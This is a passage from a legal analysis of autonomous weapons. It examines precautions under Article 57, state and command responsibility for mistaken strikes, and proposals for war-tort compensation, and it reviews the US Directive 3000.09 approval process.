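Seventy minutes into its search, the munition finds a radar vehicle, and a coach full of schoolchildren has just stopped beside it. If the operator sees the coach, Article 57 clearly applies. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend a strike when they learn that the target is a civilian object or that the strike would do excessive harm to civilians.

If jamming cut the video link twenty minutes earlier, nobody on the attacking side can see the coach. On a literal reading, this rule has not been breached, because nothing has become apparent to anyone. That reading would defeat the rule's purpose, since a force could escape the duty by not looking. The ICRC concludes that designers must enable users to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If users cannot do this, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup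 that switches the weapon off once its military purpose has ended.

Artillery shells are lawful even though, like the munition, they cannot be called back. But the longer a weapon can act after its user last checks the target area, the harder it is to treat it like a shell. The comparison is fair for a short flight, because a shell usually lands within a minute or two and the gunners' information about the target is unlikely to change much in that time. The munition flies for two hours, long enough for a family to drive into the area, stop for lunch and leave.

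Article 57 does not always require a working link to the munition. The customary version of the rule requires a party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, and under heavy jamming a link may not be feasible. The commander would then have to compensate for the missing link before launch, by narrowing the area, shortening the search or setting the munition to stop attacking when it loses contact.

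### Limits the law sets and limits it leaves open

| Feature of the radar attack | What existing law requires | What it does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Only military objectives | Whether autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature |
| Area | Small and stable enough for the commander to judge the possible strikes | A maximum number of square kilometres |
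| Duration | Short enough for that judgement to remain sound | A maximum time |
| Errors | A weapon that users can direct at military objectives | A maximum error rate |
| Contact with the operator | Everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Whether the weapon must have a data link |

The commander's area and time limits therefore depend on the place. A mission may be acceptable over twenty square kilometres of desert for two hours, but not over one square kilometre of a city for ten minutes. Because the limits are flexible, the same rules can cover very different weapons, but two careful lawyers can also approve very different missions.

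States have set firmer limits for older weapons that act without a human. In 1907, they agreed that unanchored naval mines must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. A 1996 protocol allows no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to still work after 120 days. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target object.

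These rules show that law can set limits on time, number and reliability for weapons that sense their own targets. They also weaken the claim that the general rules already contain precise limits, since states found they needed to write separate ones for mines. The one-hour rule would suit the munition quite well but does not apply, because the munition is not a naval mine.

### Whether the law already requires human control

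No article of Additional Protocol I states that a human must control a weapon after launching it. But after a 2017 meeting of experts, the ICRC wrote that the existing rules on the use of force require a minimum level of human control. Its position paper explains that IHL gives duties to people, such as "those who plan or decide" on an attack. To fulfil them, a person must judge what is excessive, what is feasible and what counts as a military advantage, all of which depend on context. Even when a machine supplies measurements, such as the heat of an engine, a human has to determine whether the attack is lawful and remains answerable for that decision.

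Russia draws a different conclusion from the same law. At the September meeting, its delegate called human control an important way to ensure that these weapons comply with IHL, but said that each state should choose the form of control. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to a United Nations transcript from the expert group, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

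At the United Nations meeting, the United States also linked control and human judgement to compliance, praising the expert group for explaining why both are necessary to uphold IHL when states use autonomous weapons. On this view, a state must have as much control as it needs to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but it has no further duty to keep a person involved. The group's report could win consensus partly because its wording fits both this view and the ICRC's. The group's chair described the report as requiring control and human judgement "to ensure compliance" with the law of armed conflict.

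The ICRC has the better argument about the decision to launch. If the commander activates the munition without knowing what it might strike, she has not done everything feasible to verify the target, however accurate the munition turns out to be. She has also not judged whether the attack is proportionate. A lawful attack therefore needs a person who knows enough about the weapon and the place to judge what may happen.

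The case for requiring a person to approve each strike is much weaker. States have long used mines, torpedoes and ship-defence guns that select a target without further human approval, and they have regulated or banned particular types without declaring that all such weapons break the general rules. The ICRC's own legal reasoning also allows for strikes without individual approval, since the ICRC accepts that users of an autonomous weapon must make their legal assessment before activation and asks for supervision afterwards only to the greatest extent feasible.

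The dispute is therefore about how narrow the commander's limits must be. Russia would let each state decide, while the ICRC would require the commander to account for every possible strike. Under a loose standard, she could claim control just by typing "radar vehicle" into a menu. Austria warned at the September meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law. The United States, which does not share the ICRC's conclusions, also wanted the group to explain further how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons.

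The ICRC distinguishes existing law from the new law it wants. In its August 2026 working paper, it says that a draft ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit reflects existing prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It treats a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting others to objects that are military by nature, as additions to that law. The ICRC had said in its position paper that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many such limits. The two papers are compatible if the limits are often the safest way to obey existing law but are not themselves legal rules. A state that used a munition against an object that is not military by nature would not break the law for that reason alone, but it would find it harder to show that it had complied.

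### States outside Additional Protocol I

Russia, China, Britain, France and Ukraine are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are not. The treaty duties therefore bind both sides in the war in Ukraine, but not Iran, the United States or Israel in their 2026 war.

States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A large 2005 ICRC study lists distinction, the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and the main precautions as custom. The United States accepts the basic principles but criticised the study's methods in 2006. An American commander of a munition like the one in the example would still have to respect distinction, judge proportionality and take feasible precautions, though her lawyers might disagree with the ICRC about details.

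Weapons reviews have less support in customary law. Türkiye told the expert group that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations, and that accepting the group's text did not mean accepting its wording as settled custom. Ukraine called reviews an emerging standard. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, it also pointed out that some states outside the Protocol review weapons effectively, while some parties to it have no review procedure. Ratification is therefore a poor guide to whether a state has reviewed its weapons.

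The Geneva Conventions bind practically every state, and their first article requires states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them in all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the duty to respect and ensure respect for IHL obliges states to determine whether weapons can be used lawfully and to make sure that their forces do use them lawfully. A state that is not party to the Protocol could hardly meet this obligation without something like a weapons review.

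### Whether greater danger brings a stricter duty

IHL sometimes explicitly sets stricter rules for particular dangers. Article 56 of the Protocol gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, because damage could release forces that kill large numbers of civilians. The customary rule requires "particular care" when attacking them. States also restricted mines after the general law had failed to protect civilians. They have not yet written stricter rules of this kind for autonomous weapons.

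The duty of precaution also rises with danger, but as ordinary care does, so the commander must make more checks when the munition might kill more people. The commander must do "everything feasible", whether the weapon is a rifle or a swarm of drones. This standard is demanding, and it seems stricter than Hand's rule, under which a person may omit a precaution if its burden outweighs the harm it is expected to prevent. But military considerations help to determine what is feasible, so attackers can still plead urgency or danger to their own troops.

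The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can limit is stricter than a duty to take more care as the danger grows. If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, no amount of care or military need makes its use lawful. But the ban applies only to the worst weapons, and a munition that is only somewhat unreliable can fall outside it.

The duty to ensure respect comes closest to a graded duty of supervision. Lawyers generally understand it as a duty of due diligence, under which a state must do what it reasonably can to prevent breaches. The standard rises with the state's influence and the gravity of the likely breach. A state has great influence over its own weapons, and thousands of munitions may share one software fault, so it should test that software more thoroughly than equipment whose failures are isolated. This conclusion is inferred from a general standard, however, and no treaty specifies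 how much more testing is enough.

IHL therefore imposes demanding duties on everyone who attacks near civilians. These duties are harder to fulfil when a machine selects the targets, but IHL does not impose a separate, stricter duty on users of autonomous weapons. A force that shelled the farmland would owe the villagers the same care as one that sent the munition, although it would have to take different precautions.

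These rules address the danger of accidental war even less. Suppose that the radar also gives the enemy early warning of nuclear attack, and that no civilians are near it. The commander could destroy it while complying with every rule on distinction, proportionality and precautions, even though its loss might lead the enemy to use nuclear weapons. The UN Charter restricts a state's decision to use force, but the law on the conduct of hostilities does not require the commander to weigh the risk that a lawful strike will widen the war.

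## How states and commanders answer in law for unlawful harm

A state may have to answer for its soldiers on stricter terms than for its other officials. Article 3 of Hague Convention IV, a 1907 treaty on land warfare, makes a warring party "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and requires a party that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeated this rule in 1977. Of all the rules now in force, it comes closest to a heightened duty, because a government cannot avoid responsibility by showing that it chose, trained and supervised its soldiers with care.

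### All acts of the armed forces

The general rule on state responsibility is narrower. Its standard statement is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a state organ, such as a ministry, a police force or an army, counts as the state's own even if officials disobey orders, provided that they act "in that capacity". A police officer who beats a prisoner against instructions is acting in that capacity, but one who hits a neighbour over a parking space is not.

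Article 91 contains no such condition. Read literally, it makes a state responsible even for an off-duty soldier who kills a civilian over a private grudge. Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, defended this reading in *State Responsibility for Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2002), mainly because a state at war controls its soldiers much more tightly than its other officials. He also pointed out that the International Law Commission had once shared this view. By 2001 the Commission had changed its mind, and its commentary cites Article 91 only as confirmation of the general rule that a state is responsible for acts committed against its orders.

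Even on Sassòli's reading, the soldier's act must be unlawful for the state to be liable. Article 91 attributes the act to the state, but other rules determine whether it broke the law. The ICRC's online casebook describes states as "strictly responsible" for everything their soldiers do, but this does not oblige a state to pay for civilians killed in a lawful attack.

The German delegation, which proposed the rule in 1907, argued that victims could rarely prove negligence by the government itself and that a claim against an individual soldier would usually be worthless. It wanted a government to answer for its troops much as an employer answers for staff. This reasoning is much closer to Sassòli's argument from control. The drafters did not rely on the danger of weapons, and their reasoning applies equally to petty theft by soldiers. Article 91 is therefore good evidence that states accept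 unusually broad responsibility for their armed forces, but weak evidence that they accept it because force is dangerous.

The two readings seldom lead to different results. In 1929, a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible for the shooting of a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, by two officers after he refused to give them money. The officers wanted the money for themselves, but they had used their rank and the means it gave them. On the same reasoning, a soldier who launched a loitering munition at a personal enemy would probably make the state responsible even under the general rule, since only the army could have given him the weapon.

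### Whose act the strike on the bus was

Article 91 covers "persons", and it still applies when a munition picks its own target, because a person decided to launch it. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that autonomous weapons therefore raise no special problem of attribution. The law on attacks binds those who plan or decide on them. The commander who sent the munition over the road was acting as part of a state organ, so her decision was the state's act, whether or not she had a guilty mind. The attack was still the state's even though the munition chose the bus after jamming had cut the link.

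Lawyers sometimes make attribution harder than it is by relying on the wrong one of the Commission's articles, a point Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) make about cyber weapons in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. The article covers private groups that a state instructs, directs or controls, and it requires a claimant to prove control over the particular operation. It does not apply when a state's own armed forces use the weapon.

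The question of state responsibility also arises if an armed group launches a munition that a foreign state supplied. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan contras did, although it had financed and equipped them. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by helping to plan and supervise a group's operations. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the looser test because it is very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation when opaque software helped to choose the target.

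Pacholska also proposes that the law treat future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation as agents of the state, though not as legal persons. Their conduct would then count directly as the state's. The aim is to avoid accusing a commander of wrongdoing when a weapon that had passed its legal review fails in conditions like those of its tests. The proposal may be unnecessary, because a state can breach its duties through any of its organs. A tribunal could find that the testers or weapons reviewers had failed, and hold the state responsible without criticising the commander.

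### When a mistake is not a breach

The families must show both that the strike was the state's act and that it broke a rule. Showing that it broke a rule is much harder if everyone involved took reasonable care.

Pacholska tests this with an example. Villagers flee an attack at night and approach a foreign army's base, carrying machetes for protection. Software guarding the base marks them as a threat, and they ignore its lights and warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile, and the commander authorises the guns to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. The villagers die in both versions. Pacholska concludes that the state broke the law in the second, because the army had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In the first, the state may have broken no rule if no other precaution was feasible.

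This conclusion depends on whether the rule of distinction requires intent, which scholars dispute. Some hold that a state breaches the ban on attacking civilians whenever its forces attack civilians, even by mistake. They point out that the treaty adds the word "wilfully" when it defines the corresponding war crime, which suggests that the basic ban does not require intent. Others reply that nobody can "direct" an attack against civilians without meaning to, so an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the ban.

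The second view has some support from judges and governments. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which heard claims from the war of 1998 to 2000, accepted that Eritrean shelling had probably destroyed civilian property. But it rejected the claim because the evidence did not show that Eritrea had aimed at civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017, an English court also described the rule as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Pacholska calls this view defensible but notes that very little case law exists outside criminal courts.

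This dispute matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. On the objective reading, a state would breach the law each time its munition mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle, and existing law would already come close to strict liability for such errors. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, the families have to rely on the duty to take precautions, which the state breaches only if it failed to take a feasible one. Their lawyers would have to ask who tested the software, who chose the road and why the munition kept searching after the link failed.

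Governments often compensate victims' families *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour and without admitting liability. Some scholars treat this as evidence that governments do not regard mistaken attacks as unlawful. Pacholska replies that governments pay on the same basis after obvious violations, so the form of payment does not show whether they consider an attack unlawful.

### Malfunction and force majeure

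*Force majeure* may excuse a state that has broken a rule. It applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state cannot use this excuse if its own conduct brought the situation about or if it had assumed the risk.

Examples involving older weapons show when a state may be excused for an accident. In 1906, French officers at target practice on a warship accidentally killed an American on a passing ship, and France had to pay because it had been careless. By contrast, the excuse might cover an aircrew whose bombs fell by accident while their aircraft was in distress, if they could not have avoided the distress.

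Albader, who sets out both of these cases, argues that no state should be able to plead *force majeure* for the errors of an autonomous weapon. Governments have heard many warnings about these errors, so they can hardly call one unforeseen. Albader applies this argument even to hacking, because no system is completely secure and a state that deploys an autonomous weapon anyway has accepted the risk that an enemy will take it over.

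The argument is convincing for errors that the armed force had measured. If tests showed that the munition misidentified 0.5% of its targets, the strike on the bus was an expected result of using it. Jamming is also a poor excuse on a front where the enemy jams every day. The argument is weaker for hidden defects and novel attacks. Under the official commentary to the Commission's article, a state does not lose the excuse merely by contributing to the situation, and it loses the excuse by accepting the risk only if it did so unequivocally. If deploying a weapon were enough to lose the excuse, no state could plead *force majeure* for any weapon, since all weapons sometimes fail.

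Pacholska distinguishes mechanical malfunctions, which lawyers usually accept as *force majeure*, from failures of design. A fin that snaps in flight and sends the munition into a bus is a malfunction. Software that mistakes the bus for an armoured vehicle is more likely to be a design failure, and the state may be responsible if its weapons review should have found the problem. The distinction will often be hard to apply, because software that misreads an unusual image may be working as its engineers built it.

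The excuse never justifies breaching a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The ICRC's casebook considers most rules of IHL to be peremptory, although lawyers disagree about this. If the casebook is right, *force majeure* would rarely excuse a breach in war. The Commission's articles also leave open whether a state with a valid excuse must still compensate victims for material loss, so the families may have a claim to money even if the state wins the argument about the snapped fin.

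### Command responsibility element by element

Criminal law condemns individuals, not only states. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Prosecutors must prove several elements, almost none of which apply to a munition.

A case for command responsibility must begin with a superior who has effective control over a subordinate. Formal rank is not enough, since the superior must be able to prevent and punish the subordinate's crimes. A commander can confine a soldier to barracks or have him arrested. She can keep an autonomous munition on the ground, but she has no control over it once the link is lost, and she can never punish it. Crootof (2016) points out in *War Torts* that even a commander who watches a weapon constantly may be unable to stop it if it reacts faster than she can.

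Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate committed a crime. This is the largest obstacle to applying it to autonomous weapons, because a war crime requires a guilty mind, which a munition does not have. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that command responsibility would never be available for what a fully autonomous weapon does. That is right if the machine is the only "subordinate", but people still launch, test and approve these weapons. If an operator deliberately sent a munition after a school bus, he would be the subordinate, and a commander who knew of his plan and let him go ahead could be liable in the ordinary way.

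Courts differ on what a superior must have known to be liable. At the Yugoslav tribunal, a superior had to know of the crimes or have reason to know. Malik and colleagues explain that in the *Blaškić* case the tribunal's appeal judges ruled that negligence was not enough and that the superior must have had information that put them on notice. The judges held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) has a broader test for military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known". A commander who never asked for an operator's disciplinary record might be safe under the tribunal's test but liable under the ICC's.

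If the law did treat a weapon as a subordinate, courts would have to decide what counts as notice. Human Rights Watch asks whether one machine's past unlawful act would be a warning about that machine alone or about every machine with the same software. It should count as a warning about all of them, because they would share the same fault. However, there might have been no specific warning before the first strike on a bus.

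Finally, the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have the offender punished. After a machine's error, commanders can take useful steps such as withdrawing the weapons from service and preserving the records, but none of these is a punishment. The doctrine exists to stop officers from tolerating their soldiers' crimes, and it makes little sense when the offender is a machine that punishment cannot deter.

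### Rewriting the doctrine for machines

Some lawyers want to adapt command responsibility so that it covers weapons. Under Crootof's version, a person would be liable for failing to take reasonable measures if she had effective control over an autonomous weapon and knew, or had reason to know, that it tended to break the law. Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer, proposes "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who buy weapons liable for failures that a proper review should have foreseen. This would fit the bus case if an official had approved the munition after too few trials.

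Crootof objects that these proposals would turn negligence into a war crime. There is a precedent from 1921, when a German court convicted a captain of causing death by negligence after he passed on what he mistook for an order to kill enemy wounded. But Crootof thinks criminal punishment should follow moral guilt and that calling careless officials war criminals would weaken the term. The objection is reasonable for small lapses but less persuasive for an official who approved thousands of munitions without reading the test results, because many national legal systems already punish people whose gross negligence kills someone. A state could prosecute such an official under its own law without calling him a war criminal.

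### Direct liability for recklessness and omission

A commander can be directly liable for her own decision to launch a weapon, as well as liable under command responsibility. Everyone agrees that she is directly liable in extreme cases, such as programming a weapon to hunt civilians. Crootof adds the case of recklessly using a weapon in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

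Courts differ on how far liability for recklessness extends. The Yugoslav tribunal held that "wilful" attacks included reckless ones, where the attacker knew of a serious risk and accepted it. The ICC's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and a person intends a result only if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the radar example, when 200 civilian vehicles were on the road, the first vehicle struck had a 36% chance of being civilian. A commander who knew this and launched anyway might be guilty under the tribunal's standard. At the ICC, her lawyers would argue that civilian deaths were the less likely result.

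Each attack with an autonomous weapon will probably go well, but a general who orders 1,000 of them knows almost for certain that the weapon will strike something it should not. If that knowledge were enough to convict, any general who carefully fought a long war would be guilty, since artillery also hits unintended targets. Courts normally judge attacks individually, so the general will escape liability unless a particular attack was itself criminal.

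Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identify a more basic gap. International law requires precautions before an attack, but it does not make the failure to take them a war crime in itself. In the bus case, an inquiry would be most likely to find a breach of this duty to take precautions. The state would be responsible for the breach, but an international prosecutor could not charge anyone unless the failure also showed that someone had intended, or perhaps recklessly accepted, an unlawful attack.

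People can also commit crimes by doing nothing. Suppose the operator still had his link, saw passengers through the bus windows and chose not to press the abort button. He had a duty to call off the attack and the means to do it, so he could be directly liable for their deaths. Crootof says the same of a commander who learns in real time that a weapon is about to commit a violation and lets it continue. An operator who had only two seconds of blurred video would not be liable on this basis.

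### War torts

Crootof proposes making the state pay compensation. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof defines a "war tort" as a serious violation of IHL that makes a state responsible, and would hold states strictly liable for war torts caused by their autonomous weapons. Prosecutors would still deal with people who acted intentionally or recklessly.

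The state that fielded the weapon, not the programmer or the commander, would pay for the injuries the weapon caused, because the state has the money and decides which weapons to buy and how to use them. Victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state would have a defence if it proved that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

Crootof gives two main reasons for choosing strict liability over negligence. First, victims could almost never show which of many programmers, manufacturers and officers had failed to take care. Second, strict liability would give a state a reason to use autonomous weapons less, as well as more carefully. It would also encourage better protection against hacking.

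Crootof presents the proposal largely as a clarification of existing law, under which a state must make full reparation for its violations. But Pacholska thinks it arguable that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. If so, it is not a war tort either, and the proposal does not cover the cases Crootof designed it for. A treaty could cover them by requiring payment for listed kinds of harm, such as the death of any civilian whom an autonomous weapon mistook for a target, whether or not the attack was unlawful. In the 1990s Michael Reisman, an American lawyer, made a broader proposal that states compensate civilians even for the incidental harm of lawful attacks with any weapon.

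The following table applies each form of liability to different versions of the bus case.

| What happened | State responsibility today | Command responsibility | Direct criminal liability | Strict liability for war torts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the passengers, could abort and did not | Yes | The commander, if she knew or should have known and did nothing | The operator | State pays |
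| The commander knew that buses used the road and that jamming was common | Yes, for omitting precautions | Her superiors, but only if her launch was a crime | The commander, if recklessness is enough | State pays |
| An official hid test results showing that the software confused buses with armoured vehicles | Yes | His superiors, but only if his act was a crime | The official, if he knew what would follow | State pays |
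| Testing was thorough and the limits were tight, but an expected error occurred | Disputed | No | No | State pays only if the treaty does not require a violation |
| A part failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed | Probably not, though compensation remains possible | No | No | State pays only if the treaty does not require a violation |

### Finding a court

A "yes" in the table does little for the families unless a court or other body will hear their claim. Traditionally, the claim belongs to their state. According to the ICRC's casebook, most writers and courts hold that a state that violates IHL owes compensation to the injured state, not to the individual victims. The families' government might abandon the claim in exchange for a ceasefire. In a civil war, if their own government launched the munition, there is no injured state to bring a claim, although human rights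 law increasingly gives victims a claim of their own.

Article 91 has not overcome this difficulty. Kalshoven's *State Responsibility for Warlike Acts of the Armed Forces* describes how governments with their own aims weakened or confused such articles at crucial moments in the drafting. Kalshoven sees the UN Compensation Commission as an attempt to honour the spirit of the 1907 rule. The Security Council created the commission after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the commission paid more than $50 billion to people, companies and governments. Iraq was liable for all direct losses from its unlawful invasion, so claimants did not have to show that a particular Iraqi soldier had broken the laws of war. But Iraq had lost the war and had oil revenue that the Council could seize, and nobody could impose such a scheme on a permanent member of the Council.

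Suing in a national court usually fails because of immunity. Human Rights Watch found that even in the United States, where courts are generally friendly to people who sue, the military is immune from claims about its policy choices, wartime combat and acts in foreign countries. A manufacturer is also immune if it followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Courts in the victims' own country would probably not help either. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italians sue Germany over crimes its forces committed in the Second World War.

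The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent. When Crootof wrote, 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal for autonomous weapons. States might find it less threatening because it could hear no other cases. Independent officials, whom Crootof calls "International Representative Plaintiffs", would bring claims for victims who had no money and whose governments preferred to stay silent. States could also pass laws that waive their immunity and let their own courts decide such claims.

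Other governments could apply pressure without going to court. Zigane points out that every state has a legal interest in the basic rules of IHL, so any state may invoke the responsibility of the state that struck the bus and take lawful measures to end the violations. A government could stop selling that state weapons, components or access to digital infrastructure. In practice, alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to do so.

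### Secrecy and the price of a death

Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness, but they would still have to show whose munition it was and, if the rule covered only autonomous weapons, that no person had selected the bus. An armed force could avoid liability by claiming that an operator had chosen the target, and the families might be unable to disprove this from the wreckage. A treaty could discourage such claims by presuming that a weapon acted autonomously unless the state produced records of a human decision.

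Such records may exist. Bo and colleagues note that digital logs could help investigators trace a strike back to the people involved, although the opacity of AI makes it harder to work out why the software chose a particular target. But the armed force keeps the logs and can classify them, and even legislators may not see them. Malik and colleagues studied six parliamentary bodies that oversee secret activities, including those of Britain, Germany and the United States, and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive notice of a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval. Their study did not cover drones, but a claims tribunal would face governments that are just as secretive.

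Human Rights Watch's main objection to no-fault compensation would remain even with full access to the records. It argues that such compensation is not accountability, because victims are also entitled to see the guilty punished and future harm deterred. A rich state might come to see payments as the price of using a convenient weapon. Crootof replies that criminal law would still apply to anyone who acted recklessly or intentionally, and that without a civil remedy, public anger after a disaster would push courts to stretch the criminal law.

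States are more willing to pay than to accept blame. The United States offered money to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655 soon after the *Vincennes* shot it down in 1988. It fought Iran's case at the ICJ, then agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million without admitting fault. Between 2001 and early 2007 it also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq. Crootof takes such payments as a sign that governments might accept liability for war torts if it carried no suggestion of a crime. The payments also show that a government can pay without a court deciding what went wrong.

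Whether payment deters harm or licenses it depends partly on the amount. In the earlier invented example, reviewing 1,000 engagements prevented nine deaths. Suppose that each review costs $200, for a total of $200,000. If the state must pay $5,000 for each death, the reviews save it only $45,000, and an armed force that cared only about its budget would skip them and pay the families. It would carry out the reviews only if each death cost it more than about $22,000. A tribunal that awarded small fixed sums could therefore give such a force a financial reason to skip precautions.

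## How armed forces write supervision into their own rules

An armed force can order its own people to take precautions even when skipping them would save money. Treaties seldom specify how to test a weapon or who must approve it, so most practical supervision depends on internal orders. The most detailed public example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. The directive binds the whole department, but it is policy rather than law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

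### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

The boundary is less clear for homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximise the chance that the seeker finds only the chosen targets. The same missile would be hard to call semi-autonomous if a crew fired it into a wide area in the hope of hitting something, so an inspector could not classify it by examining the missile alone.

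The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, but it exempts several kinds of defensive weapon and does not apply to mines.

| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself into a tank its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that stops missiles approaching a crewed ship | Autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against enemy craft | Autonomous | No |
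| Supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Autonomous | Yes |
| Munition that searches farmland for any radar vehicle | Autonomous | Yes |
| Captor mine | Outside the directive | No |

The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels is broad. An operator must be able to stop the weapon, and its targets must be "materiel", which means equipment rather than people. But military usage normally counts ships as materiel, even with a crew aboard. Unlike the exemption for crewed ships, this one isn't limited to defence against urgent or mass attacks. The uncrewed boat that sank the coastguard cutter could therefore have avoided senior review if its owners had intended it only to defend itself under supervision. The exemption applies even if a mistaken shot might start a war.

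### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

All weapons under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human in the loop, so nobody has to approve each attack, watch the weapon or keep a radio link to it. The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the place and even between functions of the same weapon. An officer may have exercised enough judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a munition.

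The directive's more detailed rules meet some of the conditions for effective supervision. Operators must be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do. The controls must be easy to understand and show the weapon's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions off. But the directive does not guarantee operators a minimum time to judge a target, or protect them if they refuse too many targets.

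These rules might not have saved the passengers on the bus. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. A munition that kept searching the intended road for the intended time would comply, even with its communications link jammed. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when they lost communications. The 2023 text omits this provision, but a drone built to choose its own targets when its link fails now needs senior review because it has an autonomous mode.

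The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Weapons must minimise failures, which means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and officials decide what is acceptable. But the directive does require them to take more care as the danger rises. Testing must meet a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so a weapon that could kill hundreds needs more testing than one that could kill two.

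### Two reviews and a waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

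For the review before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official, and the reviewers examine results instead of plans. They must verify that tests were realistic, that adequate training exists, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does not work as intended. Someone must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

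The American policy requires an approved weapon to go through both reviews again if its software, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The munition that once homed on radar signals and now recognises silent radar vehicles by their shape would probably need both reviews again. The Geneva expert group could not agree on such a rule for modified weapons, so the American policy is stricter on this point than the group's final report.

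The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Three senior people with different responsibilities then no longer have to agree, but the Pentagon must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Without such a report, outsiders could not tell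 whether the review stops bad weapons or hardly ever takes place.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which guides how American forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and NDTV carried the story. In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human in the loop initiates actions. The doctrine also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

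These passages, from a chapter about the future, do not authorise any weapon. Directive 3000.09 already permitted autonomous weapons that passed its review, but planners have changed how much autonomy they expect to need. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

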